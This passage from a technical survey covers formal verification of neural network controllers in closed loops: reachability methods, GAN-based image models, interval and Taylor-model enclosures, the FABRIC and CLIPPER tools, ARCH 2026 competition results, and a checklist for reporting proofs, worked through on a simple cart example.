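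The certificate in this work bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state, as measured by the network's own predicted values. The bound relies on those values being correct, and the certificate does not give a set of states that the loop can reach. A year later, *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) presented this method alongside reachability analysis of the loop. The method of Everett, Habibi and How, mentioned earlier for its set of measurement errors, is one such analysis.

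In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) let the error vary over time in whatever way does the most harm. For each state on a grid, they compute how close the worst error signal can bring the system to the unsafe set. In one example, a lunar rover estimates its position by camera. The set for e depends on time here because, in the dark, the error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading until the rover turns on its headlights.

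The rover's network imitates a conventional controller. Lin and colleagues also ran that controller 10,000 times from each grid state with random errors, but these runs missed many of the unsafe states that their method found. They then used the computed sets to decide how long the rover can safely drive with its lights off.

### Why images are harder to specify

For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, "within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading" describes a two-dimensional box of states, but the images a camera might take from those states have no such simple description. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels gives the network 128 inputs, and a box that limits each pixel separately would consist almost entirely of images that look like random noise. Small boxes around recorded images cover small amounts of pixel noise but leave out skid marks and changes in the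 light.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) states that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system may encounter. The engineer has to replace the camera with a model that a verification tool can analyse, and the proof then depends on that model.

A geometric camera model is the most transparent choice. Suppose a camera on the cart looks at a post 0.2 wide at the edge of the wall. The post's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 100 pixels, that width is 100 × 0.2/(x + 0.25) pixels, so for the initial set [1.5, 2.5] the post appears between 7.3 and 11.4 pixels wide. The model is exact if the engineer knows the lens and the shape and position of everything in view. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models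 of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers such models suitable for structured scenes, such as runway landing and lane keeping, but not for unstructured ones.

### A network that generates the images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to stand in for the camera. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) Their aircraft taxies at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from each image, and the steering angle is

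φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. The method has five steps:

1. Record 10,000 images in a flight simulator, from positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off.
2. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator produces images while a second network learns to tell them from the recorded ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
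3. Train a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, so that verification tools can handle it.
4. Join it to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
5. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, bound the steering angle over each cell and all permitted latent values, and work out which cells can follow which.

If the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the computed reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 s and stays there. The aircraft provably remains on the runway from most starting positions if its initial heading error is small. The result is undecided when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, and in some of those cases it probably has no room to turn.

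Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, kept the same generator but analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together, two steps at a time. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240, which means that much of the original region was over-approximation. Their definition of the reachable set lets the scene take a new value at every step.

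### What the latent variables stand for

A latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8 has no clear physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which lighting or weather a proof over that range covers. Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. On a braking car and three simple control tasks, the bounds on the margin by which the loop meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of that gain comes from proving less, because the proof covers no variation in the scene.

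Akinwande and colleagues instead give the latent variables a physical meaning. They study a car that must stop before an obstacle and whose controller acts 20 times a second. In their colour version, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They collected 13,056 frames from a driving simulator, and their image model has fewer than 29,000 parameters. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues on 10,000 cells covering distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

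| Image model | Study | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, with sun altitude | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Only three of the unresolved cells in the last row had been analysed so far. That row's result also does not apply to the benchmark's original controller, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced its distance estimator with a type of network that is easier to verify.

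In most of the falsified cells, no controller could avoid the obstacle. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. The obstacle is closer than that in almost a third of the grid's area.

The sun's altitude stayed fixed during each recorded run, but the proof allows it to change at every step. A verified cell is therefore safe when the altitude is fixed, but a counterexample could depend on the sun moving from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. Replaying the counterexample with one fixed altitude would show whether it does.

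### What a proof with generated images covers

A proof of this kind covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted states and latent values, in any order, but not real images that the generator cannot produce. The taxiing images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the proof excludes rain, other runways and possibly other stretches of the same runway. It also excludes pixel noise added to a generated image, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

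Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues likewise report no formal guarantee connecting their image model to the camera. The training images in both the taxiing and braking studies came from simulators, so even a generator that copies the simulator perfectly may not match the real camera.

A generator that produces too many kinds of image leads to "unknown" verdicts or to counterexamples with images that no camera would take. Producing too few is more dangerous, just as making an initial set too small is more dangerous than making it too large. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained appeared to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, a failure known as mode collapse. A proof using that generator would have given little assurance about images in which a dash is visible. They chose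 a better generator, but it still produced flawed images near the ends of the latent range. They therefore narrowed the range of each latent value from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removes 36% of the square of latent values. They found no significant loss in how well the generator covered the recorded images.

They measured that coverage by using a verification tool to find, for each recorded image, the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 equals changing a single pixel from white to black. They used the training images, which is a weaker test than using images the generator has never seen. Akinwande and colleagues used unseen images for the braking car and found that the GANs reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure.

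Generated images can closely match real ones in their pixels and still lead to different behaviour, so engineers should also run the loop with each kind of image and compare the trajectories. In one of Geng and colleagues' tasks, a car in a valley, an image model with a low pixel error produced trajectories that deviated from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range. They added a training penalty for differences between the controller's actions on real and generated images. The deviation fell to 0.07%, although the pixel error rose slightly. Too much weight on this penalty fits the image model to one controller instead of the camera, and the model would then be a poor test of a retrained controller.

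### A statistical bound on perception error

Another approach treats the camera and the perception network together as a sensor with bounded error, instead of modelling images. The engineer estimates the bound from the network's errors on test images whose true states are known.

Lin and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft, with test images from the same flight simulator. They chose bounds that contain a given share of the observed errors and let the error change arbitrarily within them. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline with the right heading stays on the runway for 20 s when the bounds cover up to 99.68% of the errors. When the bounds covered 99.7%, the controller was unsafe, though others with different gains still passed.

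Their controller has a gain of 0.013 on the distance from the centreline, which is Katz and colleagues' 0.74 converted from degrees to radians. Akinwande and colleagues list the heading in radians but keep the gain of 0.74. Taken literally, their formula would give a steering angle of 7.4 radians, more than a full turn, at 10 m from the centreline.

The reliability of the bounds depends on the test images, and their coverage is measured per image rather than per run. If the camera took one picture a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the 99.68% bounds. The aircraft would not necessarily leave the runway in those runs, but the proof would no longer apply to them. Bounds that cover a smaller share of errors would be exceeded in more runs. For normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard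 deviations to cover the worst case with 95% confidence. That figure is for a single reading, and 20 independent readings would all stay within the bound only about 36% of the time. Real errors are often not independent, since a shadow can mislead the network in several pictures in a row. Fewer runs may then contain an error outside the bounds, but those runs may contain several in succession.

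## Checking the property and judging a reported result

To check a closed-loop property, a tool follows the whole initial set through the loop instead of one trajectory at a time. In each control period it takes these steps:

1. Enclose the network's outputs, that is, compute a set that contains every action the network can choose from the current set of states.
2. Push the states and actions through the plant to enclose the states at the next reading and, for a property in continuous time, all the states in between.
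3. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set and the goal set.
4. Take the enclosure as the new set of states and repeat until the horizon.

The tool also searches for counterexamples, usually first because a search takes little compute. α,β-CROWN typically starts with a PGD search, then computes bounds once for the whole input set, and splits the set only if those bounds are too loose. Li and colleagues note that the result is inconclusive if time runs out first.

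Step 2 is easy for the cart, but for most plants the tool has to enclose the solution of a differential equation. A common method, also used in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026), is to guess an approximate solution with an error margin and then check the guess. Suppose the cart has continuous feedback, so that dx/dt = −x, and starts from position 1. The tool might guess that for the first 0.1 s the position stays within 0.001 of 1 − t + t²/2. Substituting this guess into the equation and integrating gives positions within 0.0003 of the same formula. The new margin fits inside the guessed one, which proves the guess. If it had not fit, the tool would have tried a larger margin.

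### What an enclosure can prove

Every enclosure is an over-approximation of the reachable states, so one that never touches the unsafe set proves the avoid property. If the enclosure does overlap the unsafe set, the verdict is "unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory reaches.

To refute an avoid property, the tool needs a run that actually enters the unsafe set. Like CORA, JuliaReach encloses the run from a single initial state to allow for numerical errors. If that enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment, the true state must be unsafe too. JuliaReach falsified the airplane benchmark this way, starting from the highest permitted value of every state variable. The airplane left the safe set within seven control periods.

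An enclosure proves a reach property if it lies inside the goal at some moment, and refutes the property if it misses the goal at every moment up to the horizon.

### The cart with plain intervals

The simplest enclosure is an interval. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the cart's next position, x + 0.5u, by adding the lowest x to half the lowest u and the highest x to half the highest u, as if x and u were unrelated.

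| Reading k | Computed positions | Computed actions | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1.5, 2.5] | −1 | [1.5, 2.5] |
| 1 | [1, 2] | −1 | [1, 2] |
| 2 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1, −0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0, 1.25] | [−1, 0] | [0.25, 1] |
| 4 | [−0.5, 1.25] | | [0.125, 0.5] |

The last computed interval overlaps the wall at −0.25, so the verdict is "unknown" although the cart is safe.

The tool introduces the error when it combines the interval of positions with the interval of actions. The bounds on the network add no error, since each interval of actions is exact for the positions beside it. The lower end of the interval at reading 3 combines position 0.5 with action −1, but the controller outputs −1 only at positions of 1 or more.

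Errors like this accumulate. When all positions are between −1 and 1, the true interval becomes half as wide at each step, while the computed interval becomes 1.5 times as wide. Everett describes this compounding as a basic difficulty of closed loops, because the network's outputs affect its next inputs.

### Splitting the initial set

The analysis loses less precision on smaller sets, so the tool can split the initial set and analyse each piece separately. Splitting it in half is not enough here. The right half, [2, 2.5], ends in [0, 0.75] and is safe, but the left half, [1.5, 2], ends in [−0.375, 0.75], which is too wide to show that it is safe.

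Four equal pieces succeed:

| Piece of the initial set | Computed at reading 3 | Computed at reading 4 |
|---|---|---|
| [1.5, 1.75] | [0.125, 0.5] | [−0.125, 0.4375] |
| [1.75, 2] | [0.25, 0.625] | [−0.0625, 0.5] |
| [2, 2.25] | [0.5, 0.75] | [0.125, 0.5] |
| [2.25, 2.5] | [0.75, 1] | [0.25, 0.625] |

No piece gets below −0.125, so the cart cannot touch the wall, even between readings. A tool that splits only the pieces that fail would leave the right half unsplit and need three pieces.

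This proof covers only 2 s. One step later, the first piece's interval extends to about −0.34, past the wall. In the long run, each extra step requires about 1.5 times as many pieces.

The number of state variables matters even more, since halving each of twelve variables gives 4096 pieces. Tools therefore choose which variables to split. Under one rule that Li and colleagues describe, the tool multiplies each variable's range by its coefficient in the current linear bound and splits the variable with the largest product. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided three of the six uncertain variables into eight parts each and one into two, and left the other two whole. This gave 1024 pieces, whereas dividing all six into eight parts would have given 262,144.

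Splitting the initial set tightens the result more for some plants than for others. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, dividing it into eight pieces cut the volume of the computed sets by 70%. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds, because a graphics processor handles the pieces in parallel. For a robot arm with ten joints, 512 pieces narrowed the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip only from 0.84 to 0.74. The range in 100,000 simulated runs was 0.48, so the true range is between 0.48 and 0.74.

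### Keeping position and action linked

Instead of splitting, a tool can keep track of how the action depends on the position. At reading 2, the cart is between 0.5 and 1.5, and over this range the controller satisfies

−x ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.25 − 0.5x

Both bounds contain x, so the tool can substitute them into the step formula before it inserts any numbers:

0.5x ≤ x + 0.5 N(x) ≤ 0.75x − 0.125

For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the left side is at least 0.25 and the right side is at most 1. The enclosure at reading 3 is therefore [0.25, 1], which is exact. From there N(x) = −x at every position, so the last enclosure is [0.125, 0.5], which is also exact. This proves the property without splitting.

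This is linear bound propagation, the core of α,β-CROWN. In a deep network, the tool works backward from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU unit that could be on or off with a straight line. The line lies above or below the unit, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. Li and colleagues explain that the lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, so the tool can search for the slope that gives the tightest bound. The bound −x above uses slope 1. With slope 0 it would be −1, and the last enclosure would be [0, 0.5], which is still good enough.

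A Taylor model keeps the link by writing each quantity as a polynomial plus an interval for the error. Let z be a number between −1 and 1 that stands for the starting position, so that x(0) = 2 + 0.5z. Then

- x(2) = 1 + 0.5z
- u(2) = −0.875 − 0.25z ± 0.125
- x(3) = 0.5625 + 0.375z ± 0.0625
- x(4) = 0.28125 + 0.1875z ± 0.03125

The last line gives [0.0625, 0.5], which is slightly wider than the true set but does not reach the wall. When the tool adds x(2) and 0.5 u(2), the two terms in z partly cancel. Plain interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation.

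Shen and Chou use Taylor models of this linear form for both the plant and the network. They note that similar tools usually convert the Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network, which loses the link at every control step. For a quadrotor, they compared their tool with immrax, which they used for plain interval analysis. immrax was slightly faster, but its bounds became infinite in up to 95% of cases.

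CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points you get by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. It has flat sides and is symmetric about its centre. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors, so its sides can curve. The factors play the same role as z, because the state and the action can share them.

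### Working backwards

A tool can also start from the unsafe set or the goal and compute which states lead into it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines both directions. The method runs forwards for most of the horizon and backwards for the last few steps, then compares the two sets where they meet.

The tool over-approximates the backward set for an avoid property, because the set must contain every state from which some disturbance leads into the unsafe set. For a reach property, it under-approximates the backward set so that the set contains only states from which every disturbance leads into the goal.

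Two steps forwards and two steps backwards are enough for the cart. The forward set at reading 2 is [0.5, 1.5], and plain interval arithmetic computes it exactly. For one step backwards from the wall, if the tool uses only the bound u ≥ −1, then x + 0.5u ≤ −0.25 is possible only when x ≤ 0.25.

But at positions up to 0.25 the controller never outputs less than −0.25, so the limit drops to x ≤ −0.125. Repeating this calculation, known as domain refinement, would move the limit toward its true value of −0.5. But −0.125 is enough, because one more step back, again with u ≥ −1, gives x ≤ 0.375, and the forward set starts at 0.5. Every earlier forward set also misses the wall, so the cart is safe for all four steps. Without refinement, that last limit would have been 0.75 and the proof would have failed.

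For a reach property, suppose the goal is [0, 0.5] at reading 4. The positions that lead there in two steps are [0, 1.5], and this interval contains the forward set. Over-approximating this interval could make the tool accept a cart that misses the goal. If the tool used [0, 1.6], for example, it would accept a cart at 1.6, which is at 0.6 two steps later.

To find such an inner set, the FABRIC tool proposes a box and checks by forward analysis whether every state in it reaches the target. Its most successful method samples points, keeps those that provably reach the target, and looks for a large box inside the region they span.

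Akinwande and colleagues trained their own controllers for three competition benchmarks. These are the results for the largest controllers:

| Benchmark | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | Both FABRIC runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

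FABRIC's headline speedup over forward analysis alone is a factor of 7.6, for the reach property of the unicycle. But one forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When both are checked, the speedup on the unicycle falls to a factor of 3.7, and FABRIC is slower than forward analysis alone on the other two benchmarks.

The improvement in the backward sets is clearer. With domain refinement, the newer tool's over-approximated sets were more than 40 times smaller than an older tool's for the unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller for attitude control. The newer tool also took less time.

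### Splitting the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, treats the whole run as one computation in which copies of the controller and the plant alternate. For the cart, there would be four copies of each. Linear bounds can then pass through several steps at once, so the tool can bound x(4) directly in terms of x(0). These joint bounds take a lot of computation, so by default CLIPPER computes a box after each step and uses joint bounds only where the check fails.

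When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the initial set, the state at a later reading, or the input range of a unit in the network. For the cart, it could split the position at reading 2 into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1. The controller is then a single linear formula in each case, −x in the first and −1 in the second. Splitting the first ReLU unit into on and off would give the same two cases. For most plants, splitting a state also tightens the bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms.

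CLIPPER estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. In the tests it never chose to split a unit. The unicycle's network has 500 units, but only seven of them could be either on or off in the first pass, so most of the error came from the plant. When both methods used 96 pieces, splitting later states as well as the initial set gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone, but took 15% to 25% longer.

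Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They count an instance as solved if the tool certifies a true specification or computes reachable sets for a false one. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven and the other three tools four each. In six of CLIPPER's ten, it certified a true specification, and in the other four it computed reachable sets for a false one. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. CORA was much faster than CLIPPER on some instances, taking 7.4 s on the robust navigation controller compared with CLIPPER's 105.5 s. CORA also produced the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER, whose boxes fit badly when the set of states rotates.

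These results are for plants that the researchers had converted to forward Euler steps. They mark four specifications as false, but several tools verified three of these in continuous time, two for TORA and one for the single pendulum.

The remaining TORA instance shows why it is useful to calculate a few steps by hand. A cart on a spring must keep its position between −2 and 2 for 20 steps of 1 s. If it starts at 0.65 with velocity −0.65, the middle of the initial set, Euler steps give a position of 0 after one step, about −1.33 after two and below −2.5 after three. The network cannot prevent this, because the arm changes the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. Every other permitted start also fails at the third step. Yet the results list this instance as certified by five tools, including CLIPPER. Those certificates cannot apply to the loop and requirement that the paper defines.

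On the image-based braking car, CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, but only 11 of those required any analysis of the network. For the other 1,105, a simple argument showed that drag stops the car in time even if the controller never brakes.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

The yearly ARCH competition runs all its tools on the same hardware, so it is the most direct comparison available. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, and each team submitted a different selection of instances.

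| Tool | Main set representations | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models for the plant, linear bounds for the network | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models for the plant, zonotopes for the network | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals and polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A missing entry in a results table can mean that the tool failed. JuliaReach could not verify the standard navigation controller, and its results table has no row for it. The immrax row counts attitude control as falsified, as immrax's own results table does.

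The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The difficulty comes mostly from the loop. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so errors can build up over 500 control steps.

Running times vary widely between tools. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach took 3,466 s. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CORA stopped without a result after 5.6 s, whereas CROWN-Reach verified the property in 67 s using 225 pieces and JuliaReach verified it in 825 s using 72. So an "unknown" from one tool doesn't suggest that a property is false, and is only weak evidence that it is hard to prove.

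The docking spacecraft benchmark remains unsolved. CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full initial set, and no result is listed for the other two tools. The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### When a reported success covers less than the specification

A correct proof can still establish less than the benchmark requires. For example, some of the 2026 competition results cover a smaller initial set than the one specified.

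CORA's results table lists the pole-balancing benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, although the proof covers only 40% of each variable's range, or about 2.6% of the initial set's volume. JuliaReach's table is stricter and lists the quadrotor benchmark as unknown because the proof covers only 10⁻¹² of the initial set's volume.

Counting how many copies of the smaller set would cover the full one helps show whether a proof could be extended. For the pole, three per variable are enough, or 81 in total. At CORA's 227 s each, they would take about five hours, if all 81 proofs succeeded. The quadrotor would need 10¹² copies, which at about 10 s each would take roughly 300,000 years. CORA's pole result could be a step towards a full proof, but JuliaReach's quadrotor proof could not be extended in this way.

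The horizon can also be shorter. The attitude-control experiments with FABRIC cover 10 steps, while the competition uses 30. Other changes are harder to spot, such as a fixed strategy for the pilot in VerticalCAS or a controller that acts continuously instead of at intervals.

### Rounding errors

The deployed controller rounds after every operation, but most proofs assume exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the numbers the format can represent near 10⁸ are 8 apart. Exact arithmetic gives 1. For the cart, 0 means standing still and 1 means full speed. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but anyone reporting a result should still state which arithmetic the proof covers. The number types in Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 make that choice explicit.

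The tool's own calculations also have rounding errors. A rigorous tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the enclosure still contains the true set. JuliaReach bases its plant analysis on interval arithmetic, which can round this way. FABRIC uses the optimisation program Gurobi, which works in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount.

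Converting a network between file formats can introduce larger differences. For the CLIPPER comparison, Akinwande and colleagues converted the controllers to immrax's format and confirmed that the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. A difference of that size is harmless for the cart, but it could matter for the pole-balancing requirement, which allows deviations of only 0.001.

An engineer can treat all these errors as a disturbance. For the cart, an error in the action has the same effect as a push of the same size, and the cart is safe with pushes of up to 0.25. Rounding errors are far smaller than that. If the proof leaves no margin, even the smallest error can invalidate it.

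### No standard format for the closed loop

VNN-LIB can describe a property of the network, but closed-loop properties still have no standard format. The competition distributes specifications as plain text, plants as program code, such as MATLAB functions, and networks in several formats. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a single file could also cover the control period and the connection between controller and plant.

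TORA shows why one is needed. Two of its controllers must reach a goal set. Sasaki and colleagues describe both as having sigmoid hidden units and a tanh output, which the loop multiplies by 11. Akinwande and colleagues instead describe one with sigmoid units, whose output f becomes 22f − 11, and one with ReLU hidden units and a tanh output, which they multiply by 11. A sigmoid output is always between 0 and 1, so if it were only multiplied by 11, the motor could never turn the arm in the negative direction. A reader who followed the competition report for that network would therefore analyse a different loop. Benchmark names also vary, and the pole-balancing benchmark is "CartPole" in CORA's results but "Balancing" in CROWN-Reach's.

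### What a claim must state

Until a standard format exists, anyone claiming a proof has to state these points explicitly. The right-hand column shows them for the cart's proof with four pieces.

| Point | What to state | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Avoid, reach or both, and whether it covers every trajectory or only some | Every trajectory avoids the unsafe set |
| Sets | Unsafe and goal sets, with units | Unsafe: x ≤ −0.25; no goal |
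| Horizon | Length of time, and whether the property applies between readings | 2 s, including between readings |
| Arrival (reach only) | Whether each start may arrive at its own time | Does not apply |
| Network | The exact file, and any scaling of inputs and outputs | N as defined, without scaling |
| Plant | Differential equation or step formula, and any approximation | dx/dt = u, for which the step formula is exact |
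| Timing | Control period, whether the action stays constant, and any delay | 0.5 s, constant action, no delay |
| Initial set | The set in the proof, and its share of the set in the specification | [1.5, 2.5], the full set |
| Disturbances and measurement errors | Their limits, and whether they may change during a run | None |
| Arithmetic | Real or floating-point numbers, and how the tool handles its own rounding | Real numbers, calculated exactly by hand |
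| Verdict | Verified, falsified with a counterexample, or unknown | Verified, with a margin of 0.125 |
| Method | Tool, version, settings and any splitting | Plain intervals, four equal pieces |
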